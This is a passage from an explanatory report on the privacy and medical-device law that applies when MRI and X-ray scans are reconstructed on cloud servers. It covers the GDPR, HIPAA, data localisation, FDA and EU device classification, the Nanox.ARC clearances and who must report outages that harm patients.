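The GDPR allows personal data to leave the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) under certain conditions. The simplest condition to meet is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country protects data about as well as the EU does. Without one, the sender usually signs standard contractual clauses, a set of terms that the Commission has approved, and checks whether the other country's laws would prevent the recipient from keeping to them.

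The EU's adequacy decision for the US covers only companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The EU adopted it in 2023, after its top court had annulled two earlier arrangements because of US surveillance. EU law requires independent oversight of data protection, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the companies' promises under the framework. On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss FTC members at will.

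In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), the privacy group noyb counts 259 places where the Commission's decision relies on the FTC, and argues that the whole framework has collapsed. In a letter to the Commission, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, Talus (2026) raised concerns about the ruling on behalf of the joint board of Europe's data protection regulators and asked for a review of the framework.

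Another dispute concerns the Data Protection Review Court, a US body that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance. The court belongs to the executive branch, and noyb points out that its independence rests on an executive order, which the president can change. *Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress mechanism* (Propp and Swire, 2026) argues that the ruling does not remove this protection.

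*EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that the framework remained in force in November, with more than 3,700 participants. A US official told a conference that month that complaints go through the company, an independent dispute body and arbitration before they reach the FTC. A Commission official said the judgment mainly concerned the framework's commercial side and did not affect standard contractual clauses.

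Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, is also trying to have the framework annulled, but the EU's General Court dismissed his case in September 2025. He appealed the next month, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025), and the Court of Justice had not ruled by mid-November 2026. Max Schrems, whose cases ended the two earlier arrangements, was preparing another challenge.

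A European clinic can therefore use a US server today if the company running it has joined the framework. The clinic should still have standard clauses ready, because the Court allowed no transition period when it annulled the previous arrangement in 2020. The clauses are only a partial backup, since they also depend on limits on US surveillance. To be safe from a ruling against the framework, a clinic needs a server in Europe or its own GPU.

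The US CLOUD Act can require an American company to hand over data it controls, wherever it stores them, including in Europe. In June 2025, Microsoft France's legal director told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that such data would never go to US authorities without French approval, though he said this had never happened. Encrypting a scan would not prevent a handover, because the server has to decrypt the scan to process it.

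Some countries add their own rules for hosting health data. France requires a certificate called HDS (*hébergeur de données de santé*) for companies that host patient data on behalf of care providers. The current version of the standard requires them to store the data in the European Economic Area and to disclose any access from outside it. French rules exempt companies that receive data briefly to enter, format or digitise it. A service that reconstructs a scan and deletes it five minutes later might argue that it is formatting data, but a buyer should still ask for the certificate.

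In Germany, providers in the statutory health system may use a cloud service only if it has a C5 attestation, an auditor's report based on security criteria from the federal cybersecurity office. Since July 2025, the report has had to show that the security measures worked over a period, not just that they were well designed. The data must stay in Germany, the rest of the European Economic Area, Switzerland, or a country with an adequacy decision. Standard contractual clauses do not satisfy this rule, so if the EU-US framework ended, German providers would have to stop using servers in the US.

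HIPAA has no general ban on foreign servers, but HHS expects clinics to include server location in their risk analysis. A Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, restricts deals that give companies linked to China, Russia, Iran and other "countries of concern" access to bulk sensitive data on Americans. For health data, bulk means data on more than 10,000 people within 12 months, even if the data are coded or encrypted. The rule bans selling such data to these companies and permits cloud contracts with them only under specified security requirements. A clinic that scans 2,500 patients a year stays below the threshold, but a device maker that collects scans of ten new patients a day from each of 500 US clinics exceeds it on the third day.

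### How long the server may keep a scan

The GDPR allows a controller to keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose of the processing requires, but sets no fixed period. National law often requires a hospital to keep patient records for many years, but that duty belongs to the hospital and does not justify a second archive at the server company. If the purpose is reconstruction, the company needs the raw data for minutes, or for a few days if it has to investigate a failed job.

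HIPAA doesn't limit how long the company can keep its copy of the image during the contract, so the agreement should set a limit. For example, it could require the company to delete its copy as soon as the clinic confirms that the image arrived. The company then needs to keep only the scan's code and the record of software and settings.

### Using patients' scans to train a model

The maker can't train a network on a patient's scan under the permission that covered reconstructing it, because training helps the maker and future patients rather than the patient who was scanned.

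Under HIPAA, the maker can train on patient data if patients authorise it in writing. A review board can waive this requirement for research if the privacy risk is minimal and the research could not practicably be done without both the waiver and the patient data. The maker can also train on de-identified data, but it may de-identify a clinic's data for this purpose only if its business associate agreement with the clinic permits it. Many patients would not expect a contract between two companies to decide what happens to their scans. A clinic that objects should remove this permission from the agreement before signing.

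The GDPR treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data. For health data, the researcher also needs an exception under Article 9, usually explicit consent or a research law with safeguards. National research laws differ, so a device maker that collects scans from five countries may have to meet different requirements in each.

It can be hard to tell research from product development. Under the Council's June draft of the Digital Omnibus, research could serve commercial interests but should be methodical and independent and add to society's general knowledge. A company that publishes how it improved low-field images has a better claim to be doing research than one that keeps the method and results secret.

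The Digital Omnibus would also make it easier to train AI on personal data. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the Council's text assumes companies have an overriding legitimate interest, so they could train on almost any personal data without asking. But legitimate interest is a ground under Article 6, and health data also need an exception under Article 9. The June draft relaxes Article 9 only for sensitive data that end up in a training set despite the developer's efforts to keep them out. A developer that trains a network on brain scans collects health data on purpose, so it could not use that exception.

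The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that took effect in March 2025, sets up another route. Hospitals and other holders of health data will have to make it available for approved purposes, including research and training algorithms for medical devices. An applicant needs a permit from a national body and must work on the data inside a secure computing environment, without taking personal data away. The regulation bans attempts to identify patients and lets them opt out, but does not require their consent. Most of these provisions apply from March 2029, so a maker that wants to train a model now cannot rely on them.

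Supporters of consent argue that a patient who comes to a clinic with a headache has not agreed to supply a company with training data. Head scans remain identifiable, and a patient who objects after training may be unable to remove the scan's influence on the network. In that case, patients have a real chance to refuse only if they are asked first. Asking also gives the clinic a reason to explain who will profit.

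Supporters of research exemptions reply that requiring consent can make the training data less representative. Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have had a serious stroke. If 80% of the other patients agree but only 30% of the stroke patients can be asked and say yes, strokes make up just 4% of the training scans. The network then has fewer examples to learn from for some of the patients who need it most. Tracing thousands of past patients may also be impossible, and some will have died.

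This argument is stronger for old archives than for new scans. A clinic that scans ten people a day can ask each of them for permission at the time, and ask relatives where the law allows it. For archives, an independent committee could approve a specific project, with public notice and a right to opt out. Neither arrangement justifies letting the maker keep every scan for any future product.

### A scan from Mbarara on a server in France

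HIPAA would not apply if the clinic in Mbarara sent a patient's brain scan to Microsoft's cloud in France, along the route that Guallart-Naval and colleagues tested. The Ugandan clinic is not a covered entity, and Microsoft, although American-owned, would not be working for one. It could apply if a US hospital ran the clinic or had commissioned the scan for its own patient. The Justice Department's rule would not normally apply either, because it concerns data on Americans.

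Uganda's Data Protection and Privacy Act of 2019 applies to the clinic. The GDPR applies to the server company if it has an establishment in the EU, such as a subsidiary that runs the data centre. According to European Data Protection Board guidelines, a clinic outside the EU does not become subject to the GDPR just because it hires a European processor.

| Step | Ugandan act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
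| Scan in Mbarara | Clinic registers with the regulator, informs the patient and obtains consent | Does not apply to the clinic |
| Upload to France | France must protect the data at least as well as Uganda does, or the patient must consent | No restriction on data coming in |
| Reconstruction | Clinic needs a contract that requires the company to keep the data secure | Company needs an Article 28 contract and Article 32 security |
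| Return of the image | No further condition | Company needs a ground for a transfer to Uganda |
| Data breach | Clinic tells the regulator immediately | Company tells the clinic without undue delay |

The Ugandan act has a general exception to its consent requirement for medical purposes, but its separate rule on health records does not repeat that exception. The clinic should therefore ask for consent whenever the patient is able to give it. The patient may have a real choice about sending data to the server for scans that the control computer can also reconstruct, but not for radial scans, which it cannot reconstruct.

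Judging by its law, France meets the Ugandan act's condition for transfers, since the GDPR is at least as strict as the act. The clinic should still keep a written comparison of the two laws, because Uganda's data protection office could question its transfers. In July 2025, the office found that Google had sent Ugandans' data abroad without meeting the act's conditions, and ordered it to register. If the company's support staff in the US can open the scan, the clinic has to assess US protection as well.

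Sending the image back to the clinic is legally a transfer out of the EU, even though the patient and the clinic are both in Uganda. Uganda has no adequacy decision, so the company and the clinic would normally sign the version of the standard contractual clauses written for a processor that returns data to a foreign controller. This version imposes the fewest obligations, and the clinic should not have to negotiate it separately for each scan.

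Some of the test files travelled through South Africa or Israel. Passing through a country's cables is not normally a transfer under the GDPR, because nobody there receives the data. South Africa's data protection law has an exception for foreign organisations that use equipment there only to forward personal information, but it may not apply if a relay stores the file, even briefly. Israel has an EU adequacy decision and South Africa does not, though neither affects what Ugandan law requires. The clinic should ask the cloud company for written confirmation that the file stays encrypted in transit and that only the server in France stores it.

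Several of the project's researchers work at public institutions in Spain. If they decided how to use patients' scans, they would be controllers established in the EU and would need their own legal grounds under Articles 6 and 9, and possibly an impact assessment. Before the first clinical scan, the partners should agree in writing whether the Spanish team is providing a service to the clinic or conducting its own research.

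### Should health data stay in the country?

Uganda lets health data leave the country under conditions, but some of its neighbours have stricter rules, known as data localisation. Rwanda requires organisations to store personal data in the country unless the regulator authorises storage abroad. Kenya requires a local server, or at least a local copy, for health data used for purposes other than direct care.

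Supporters argue that rights are of little use if nobody can enforce them. Uganda's regulator can visit a server in Kampala, but it has to ask for help to inspect one in France. A foreign government may also gain access to the data, and a foreign company may cut off the service. The economic argument is that a company could train a network on Ugandan patients' data and then sell the network to Ugandan clinics at a price they can't afford. In *AI*, noyb makes a similar complaint about Europe, where it expects data to flow to US and Chinese companies because few European firms have the data and capital to compete.

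Opponents of localisation reply that thieves can attack a server in any country, and that a small local data centre may have fewer people to defend it. Localisation can also deprive patients of the slowest reconstructions, which are impractical on a scanner's own computer. Guallart-Naval and colleagues write that cloud processing could help make good MRI processing "globally accessible". They have an interest in this outcome, since the team includes Microsoft researchers and three co-founders of PhysioMRI Tech, a scanner company. But the gap in computing time they measured is large enough to matter to patients.

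The law could resolve much of the dispute by treating storage and processing separately. The clinic can keep the raw data and the finished image in Uganda, while a foreign server holds a copy for a few minutes. The regulator can then get the full record, and the clinic can move to another server if the company withdraws. A contract can ban training on the scans, or allow it in return for a free licence for Ugandan hospitals. A foreign government or a dishonest employee could still copy the scan during those few minutes.

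A country that considers this risk too great can require health data to be processed within its borders, but it then has to provide the computers, for example a GPU server that several clinics share. If it bans foreign processing before such a server exists, clinics like the one in Mbarara will have to diagnose patients from distorted images or refer them to a larger hospital.

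## Getting approval for software that runs off the device

Medical device law governs whether a company may sell software that processes a scan on a server, while privacy law governs whether a clinic may send the scan there. A regulator can treat the software as part of the scanner, as a separate medical device, or as ordinary software that device law doesn't cover. This choice affects who applies for approval, what evidence they need and who is responsible for a failure.

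### Part of the scanner, a separate device or ordinary computing

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA infers that intent from labels, advertising and other evidence, regardless of where the software runs. A program that a university uses to study MRI noise can be a research tool, but the same program on the same server is a medical device if a company sells it to detect strokes.

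The FDA sorts devices into three classes, from I (lowest risk) to III, and each type of device has a rule that describes its function. These are the relevant rules in eCFR's *Title 21*, the government's online edition of the FDA's regulations, as of August 2026:

| Rule | What it covers | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 892.1000 | MRI devices that present images of the body | II |
| 892.1740 | X-ray systems that image one plane of the body, with their signal analysis equipment and accessories | II |
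| 892.1750 | CT systems that produce cross-sections by computer reconstruction | II |
| 892.2050 | Systems that process medical images for a trained reader | II |
| 892.2020 | Equipment that transfers images between devices | I, no 510(k) needed |

The MRI rule describes a device that presents images. A scanner that records only k-space data can't do this until software reconstructs the images, so that software completes the scanner's function wherever it runs. Section 892.2050 applies to software such as SwiftMR, which starts from finished images. In June 2026 the FDA added section 892.2055, for machine-learning software that takes measurements from images under a predetermined change control plan. That software also starts from images, so the new rule doesn't cover reconstruction.

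The FDA has applied the MRI rule to GE HealthCare's AIR Recon DL, a neural network that reduces noise and ringing during MRI reconstruction. According to Innolitics' *AIR Recon DL*, the FDA first cleared it under that rule as a new feature of one scanner, the SIGNA Premier, and in June 2022 cleared it under the same rule for GE's 1.5, 3 and 7 tesla systems generally. GE makes both the software and the scanners, so these clearances don't show how the FDA would classify an independent company's program that reconstructs raw data from several makes of scanner. Such a company can ask the FDA in writing which rule applies before preparing an application.

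Some of the software that sends data to the server falls outside device law. In 2016, Congress excluded software that only transfers, stores, displays or converts the format of device data, unless its maker intends it to interpret or analyse the data. This exclusion probably covers the Tyger code that divides a file into blocks and the MaRGE code that converts that file to MRD, but it does not cover the container that computes the image. The maker of the whole system must still test the transfer, because a lost block can spoil the image whether or not the transfer program is legally a device.

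### Who counts as the manufacturer

Under the FDA's quality rules, the manufacturer is anyone who designs, makes, assembles or processes a finished device, including a company that writes the specifications and has others build it. If a scanner company licenses a noise-removal network from a university, runs it on Microsoft's servers and sells the whole system for diagnosis, it is the manufacturer, while the university supplies a component and Microsoft supplies a service.

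These roles can change without any change to the technology. If the university sells its network directly to hospitals for diagnosis, it becomes the manufacturer of a separate device and needs its own clearance. The same applies to Microsoft if it offers its own reconstruction program for diagnosis. Renting out a GPU does not make a company a manufacturer, because the FDA's policy on device software excludes companies that provide only infrastructure, such as hosting or an internet connection.

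The cloud company may therefore have the most control over whether images come back, yet have no direct obligations to the device regulator. The manufacturer has to impose the necessary duties by contract. Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard that requires manufacturers to evaluate and monitor their suppliers. The contract with a cloud host should require the host to give notice before changing the server, provide access to the server's logs, and telephone the manufacturer when the server fails.

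Publishing open-source code such as MaRGE or Tyger for research does not in itself make its developers device manufacturers. A company that packages the code and sells it for diagnosis is responsible for all of it, including parts written by outside volunteers. The company has to choose a fixed version, test it, watch for security flaws and repair them, even if the original developers no longer maintain the code.

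It is less certain whether a hospital needs approval for a system it assembles itself from open code. US law exempts licensed practitioners from registration and 510(k) clearance if they make or alter devices solely for use in their own practice. The EU lets a health institution make devices for its own patients if, among other conditions, it has a suitable quality system, no equivalent product on the market meets the patients' needs, and it doesn't transfer the device to another legal entity. A regional hospital that reconstructs scans for ten independent clinics, as in the shared-GPU example, would struggle to rely on either exemption.

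Under EU law, a person who modifies a device already on the market in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's duties. A technician might do this by editing one line of a configuration file to replace an approved software container with a newer one from a public registry.

### Nanox.ARC: one X-ray system, with or without a cloud

Nanox.ARC is an X-ray system that lets the buyer choose where reconstruction runs. It uses tomosynthesis to produce slices from pictures taken with five small X-ray tubes. The FDA (2023) cleared the first version (K222934) as a single tomographic X-ray system under section 892.1740, with no separate clearance for the cloud software.

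For the 510(k) comparison with an existing device, Nano-X chose an Agfa system that did all its processing on local hardware. In its summary, Nano-X lists local versus cloud processing among the "minor differences" that it says raise no new questions of safety or effectiveness, along with the number of tubes and the use of a tablet as the control console.

This is defensible for image quality, because the same program should compute the same slices in either place. It is harder to defend for availability, because an internet failure could not stop the Agfa system from reconstructing images. If a failed upload destroys the only copy of the data, an X-ray patient also needs a second dose of radiation, which an MRI patient would not. However, the FDA cleared Nanox.ARC only for use alongside conventional radiography, so a doctor would often still have an ordinary X-ray image during an outage.

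Two more clearances followed. Innolitics' *Nanox.ARC* reproduces the summary for K242395, which extended the system's use from bones and joints to the lungs, abdomen and sinuses. Innolitics' *Nanox.ARC X* reproduces the summary for K250850, which covers a redesigned model with its electronics inside the machine. None of the three summaries reports a test of how the system handles a lost connection or a delayed result.

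| Clearance | Date | Tests in the public summary | Lost connection or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| K222934 | April 2023 | 17 kinds of laboratory test, 12 phantom exams, 9 healthy volunteers | None reported |
| K242395 | December 2024 | Clinical samples, a chest phantom, patient weight, system performance | None reported |
| K250850 | April 2025 | 14 kinds of laboratory test, no clinical tests | None reported |

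In the 2023 summary, the heading "system performance" refers to the resolution and accuracy of the machine's movements, not to the network. That summary and the one for K250850 both list software verification and usability. Nano-X may have tested lost connections as part of either, but the summaries don't show individual test cases. The 2023 summary is marked as volume 5 of 21, so most of the application is not public, and a buyer should ask Nano-X for the relevant test reports.

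A buyer should also ask how Nano-X removes and restores patient identities, because the summaries differ on this. The two later ones describe the X-ray data as "anonymized" before reconstruction and the finished images as "re-identified" afterwards, so the data are pseudonymised rather than anonymous. The 2023 summary doesn't mention this step, although the one for K242395 reports no technological differences from the earlier system. Nano-X may have had the step from the start, or may have added it later and not counted it as a difference.

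In 2023 the customer could keep the database of scan settings locally or in Nanox.CLOUD. The later summaries describe that choice for reconstruction and conversion to DICOM, but describe the database only as hosted by Nanox.CLOUD. A clinic that pays for local reconstruction could therefore still depend on the cloud to set up an examination. It can check by disconnecting a demonstration machine from the cloud and trying to scan a phantom.

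In February 2026, the FDA (2026) cleared another Nano-X program, TAP2D, under its own number, K252649. It runs on the same Nanox.CLOUD and turns one picture from a completed scan into an enhanced 2D view that radiologists can use beside the slices. Nano-X describes the software as both a medical device in itself and an accessory to the X-ray system. The FDA classified it under the X-ray rule but also gave it LLZ, the product code for image processing under section 892.2050.

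The two programs run in one cloud but have different legal positions because they do different jobs. The X-ray system can't produce slices without the reconstruction program, whereas TAP2D gives the radiologist a supplementary view. In its comparison with Nanox.ARC X, Nano-X lists the processing location as "Same". Cloud processing entered this product line in 2023 as a minor difference from a local system, and by 2026 it was a similarity between products. None of these products' public summaries reports what happens when the cloud is unavailable.

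### What an application should contain

A US application for software needs a risk analysis, which lists what can go wrong, how likely and serious each failure is, and how the maker reduces the risk. For remote processing, the list should include images that are missing, late, computed by the wrong software version or filed under the wrong patient.

Small risks add up when many clinics share a server. If 500 clinics each do ten scans a day on 250 days a year, they do 1.25 million scans a year. In the availability example used earlier, the internet, cloud and application together were down for about 1.5% of the time, which would delay about 19,000 of those scans. If one delay in 10,000 causes serious harm, about two patients a year would be seriously harmed. If the plain local image is good enough in nine out of ten of those cases, the figure falls to about one patient every five years. The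 maker would have to justify each of these numbers. The nine-in-ten figure is the hardest to justify because it depends on what doctors can safely decide from the plain image.

The maker can test the network failures directly by cutting the connection before the upload, halfway through it, and after it but before the image returns. It can also slow the link to the minimum speed on the label. In each case the operator should see a warning, the raw data should survive, and the image should eventually reach the right record.

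Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act adds cybersecurity duties for any device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The application must include:

- a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, with a way for outsiders to report them
- processes that give reasonable assurance that the device "and related systems" are secure, with regular patches and faster ones for critical flaws
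- a software bill of materials, which lists every commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf component

The words "related systems" cover servers that the maker controls, so the maker cannot limit its security work to the scanner. The duties apply to applications submitted from 29 March 2023, so they covered Nano-X's later applications but not its first. The company tested TAP2D against the June 2025 edition of the FDA's cybersecurity guidance, which treats availability as a security objective alongside confidentiality. The guidance also recommends analyzing how one attack could harm many patients at once.

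The FDA published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, its draft guidance for AI devices, in January 2025. The draft recommends that makers describe the training data, test the model on relevant groups of patients and explain how they will monitor it after sale. Its appendices include a model card (a short standard description of a model) and a sample 510(k) summary that contains one. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA made finalising the guidance a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October. The final version will still be advice rather than law. If makers follow the sample summary, the public will learn more about a device's model, though not necessarily about its network.

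The label should give the network requirements as numbers that a clinic can check. For the low-field brain scan, it might specify an upload speed of at least 2 Mbit/s and an image within four minutes. At that speed, a 32 MB file takes 128 seconds to send, and computation adds about 84 seconds. The label should also list which scans still produce a local image without a connection, and include a warning that radial scans produce none.

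### Rule 11 and the AI Act in Europe

In the EU, a medical device needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation. For devices above the lowest risk class, an independent company called a notified body has to check the device first. Under MDCG 2019-11, guidance that the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group revised in June 2025, software can be a medical device if it does more than store, transmit or search data and does so for the benefit of individual patients. This applies whether the software runs in a cloud, on a phone or inside a scanner. Reconstruction software used for a patient's diagnosis meets both conditions.

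Under the regulation's Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is usually in class IIa. It moves to IIb if a decision based on the information could cause serious deterioration in a person's health or lead to surgery, and to III if the decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A different rule puts MRI scanners in class IIa and diagnostic X-ray systems in IIb. Software that drives a device or influences its use takes that device's class.

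Selling server software separately from the hardware can therefore affect its class. A maker that sells a low-field MRI scanner and its server software as one device might place the whole device in Class IIa. If another company sells the reconstruction software separately for diagnosing acute stroke, a notified body could apply Rule 11 and put it in Class IIb or III, because a wrong image could lead to a fatal decision. Makers should ask a notified body about the class early, since a higher class requires more evidence and closer scrutiny.

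The EU regulation also covers a device that a company uses to provide a diagnostic service over the internet to someone in the EU, even if the server is outside Europe and the company never sells the device in the EU. It is more explicit than US law about network requirements. The maker must specify the minimum hardware, network characteristics and security measures for running the software, and must reduce the risks from a single fault. A lost connection is an obvious fault to test.

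The EU's AI Act adds requirements for AI in devices that must be assessed by a notified body, which includes most neural-network reconstruction. The maker has to manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep automatic logs, allow human oversight and make the system accurate, robust and secure. The act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. These requirements were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but Parliament and the Council agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 August 2028.

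The requirements may change again before then. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of device law under which most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices, though the Commission could later write similar requirements into device law. The proposal would also revise Rule 11, which could put some software in a lower class. Parliament and the Council have not adopted the proposal, so a maker preparing an application now should follow the existing Rule 11 and keep the records that the AI Act will require.

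### Britain and countries with little device regulation

Great Britain accepts devices with a CE mark, while Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation. Britain's own rules are based on older EU directives and leave much software in the lowest class, where the maker declares compliance without an outside check. In October 2026, US and British regulators discussed frameworks "better suited" to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. That discussion has not changed the rules for reconstruction software.

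Many countries have few rules for medical devices or few staff to enforce them. Uganda's National Drug Authority mainly regulates medicines and controls a limited range of devices. The World Health Organization recommends that regulators with limited resources rely on approvals from elsewhere. This saves effort but works poorly if the product differs from the one approved. For example, a manufacturer could get US clearance for one version of its software but run a different version on the server that Ugandan clinics use.

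A clinic in such a country should ask for the clearance number and the exact version it covers, then compare that version with the one recorded in its images. It should also check the intended use, because approval for general imaging does not show that a doctor can rule out a stroke with the device. If no regulator requires the maker to report serious incidents, the clinic can require this in the contract. The Mbarara scanner is still a research system and has not reached this stage.

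### Who reports an outage that harms a patient

Suppose a hospital relies on remotely reconstructed brain images, the server fails for 40 minutes, and a stroke patient who gets treatment late is left disabled. The legal duty to report falls mainly on the manufacturer:

| Party | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Reports a death to the FDA and the maker, and a serious injury to the maker, within 10 working days | National rules apply; EU law tells countries to encourage reports from health workers |
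| Manufacturer | Reports to the FDA within 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public | Reports to the national authority within 15 days, or 10 for a death or unexpected serious deterioration |
| Cloud host | No device report; tells the maker what the contract requires | No device report, though it may have to tell a cybersecurity authority about a large outage |

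The EU shortens the manufacturer's reporting deadline to two days for a serious threat to public health, which might include a central failure that affected hundreds of hospitals. In the US, an outpatient diagnostic centre has the same reporting duty as a hospital, but a doctor's office does not.

Whether a manufacturer must report an outage can depend on its cause. The FDA defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or to perform as intended, and those specifications include every claim on the label. If the manufacturer promised an image within four minutes, a server failure that prevents this is a malfunction. If the clinic's own internet link failed, the manufacturer might argue that the device worked as labelled. But it must also report a death or serious injury if poor design or inadequate labelling may have contributed, and selling a scanner with no fallback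 or warning could count as either.

Outages that harm nobody are much less visible. Manufacturers have to report a malfunction only if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. FDA's *Product Classification* lists MRI systems as eligible for summary malfunction reporting, which lets manufacturers combine similar malfunctions in one quarterly report. Hospitals don't have to report malfunctions that injure nobody, though they can do so voluntarily. They should keep their own record of every outage, with the times, the patients affected and what staff did instead, because the manufacturer's records may not include failures between the hospital and the server.

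### Do device rules fit a continuing service?

Critics argue that device law is better suited to manufactured machines than to services that have to work every day. A clearance is based on evidence from a particular time. No general US device rule sets a minimum availability for a remote server, and the FDA states in its clearance letters for Nanox.ARC that its device centre doesn't evaluate contract liability warranties. Regulators are therefore unlikely to have reviewed a promise of 99.9% availability in a sales contract. From 2017 to 2022 the FDA piloted a different model, in which it assessed software companies as well as their individual products, and concluded that such a system would need new legislation.

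Defenders of the present rules reply that the maker's duties continue after clearance. In its letter for TAP2D, the FDA reminds Nano-X that it must correct faults, report injuries, and review and approve design changes, including those that don't need a new application. These duties last as long as the company supplies the device, and they cover faults that exist only on a server, such as the one behind the Philips recall.

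Many of these duties take effect only after someone notices a problem, although the defenders are right about the scope of the law. The Philips fault lasted two years under the same quality rules. US rules also do little for a clinic whose supplier closes a service. The general duty to warn the FDA about interruptions covers certain critical devices in connection with public health emergencies.

The EU has gone further on both points. Since January 2025, manufacturers have had to give six months' notice before interrupting or stopping the supply of a device if serious harm to patients is reasonably foreseeable. The rule refers to the supply of a device, so a manufacturer might dispute whether it covers switching off a server. A new product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, leaves less room for that argument. It treats a digital service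 as a component if the product needs the service to perform one of its functions. An injured patient can seek compensation from the manufacturer if the harm was caused by a defect in a service under the manufacturer's control.

A maker can close part of the US gap without waiting for Congress by including turnaround time and availability in the device's specifications and label. If the service then fails to meet them, the failure is a malfunction as well as a broken contract. The maker must investigate it, and must report it to the FDA if a repeat would be likely to cause serious harm.
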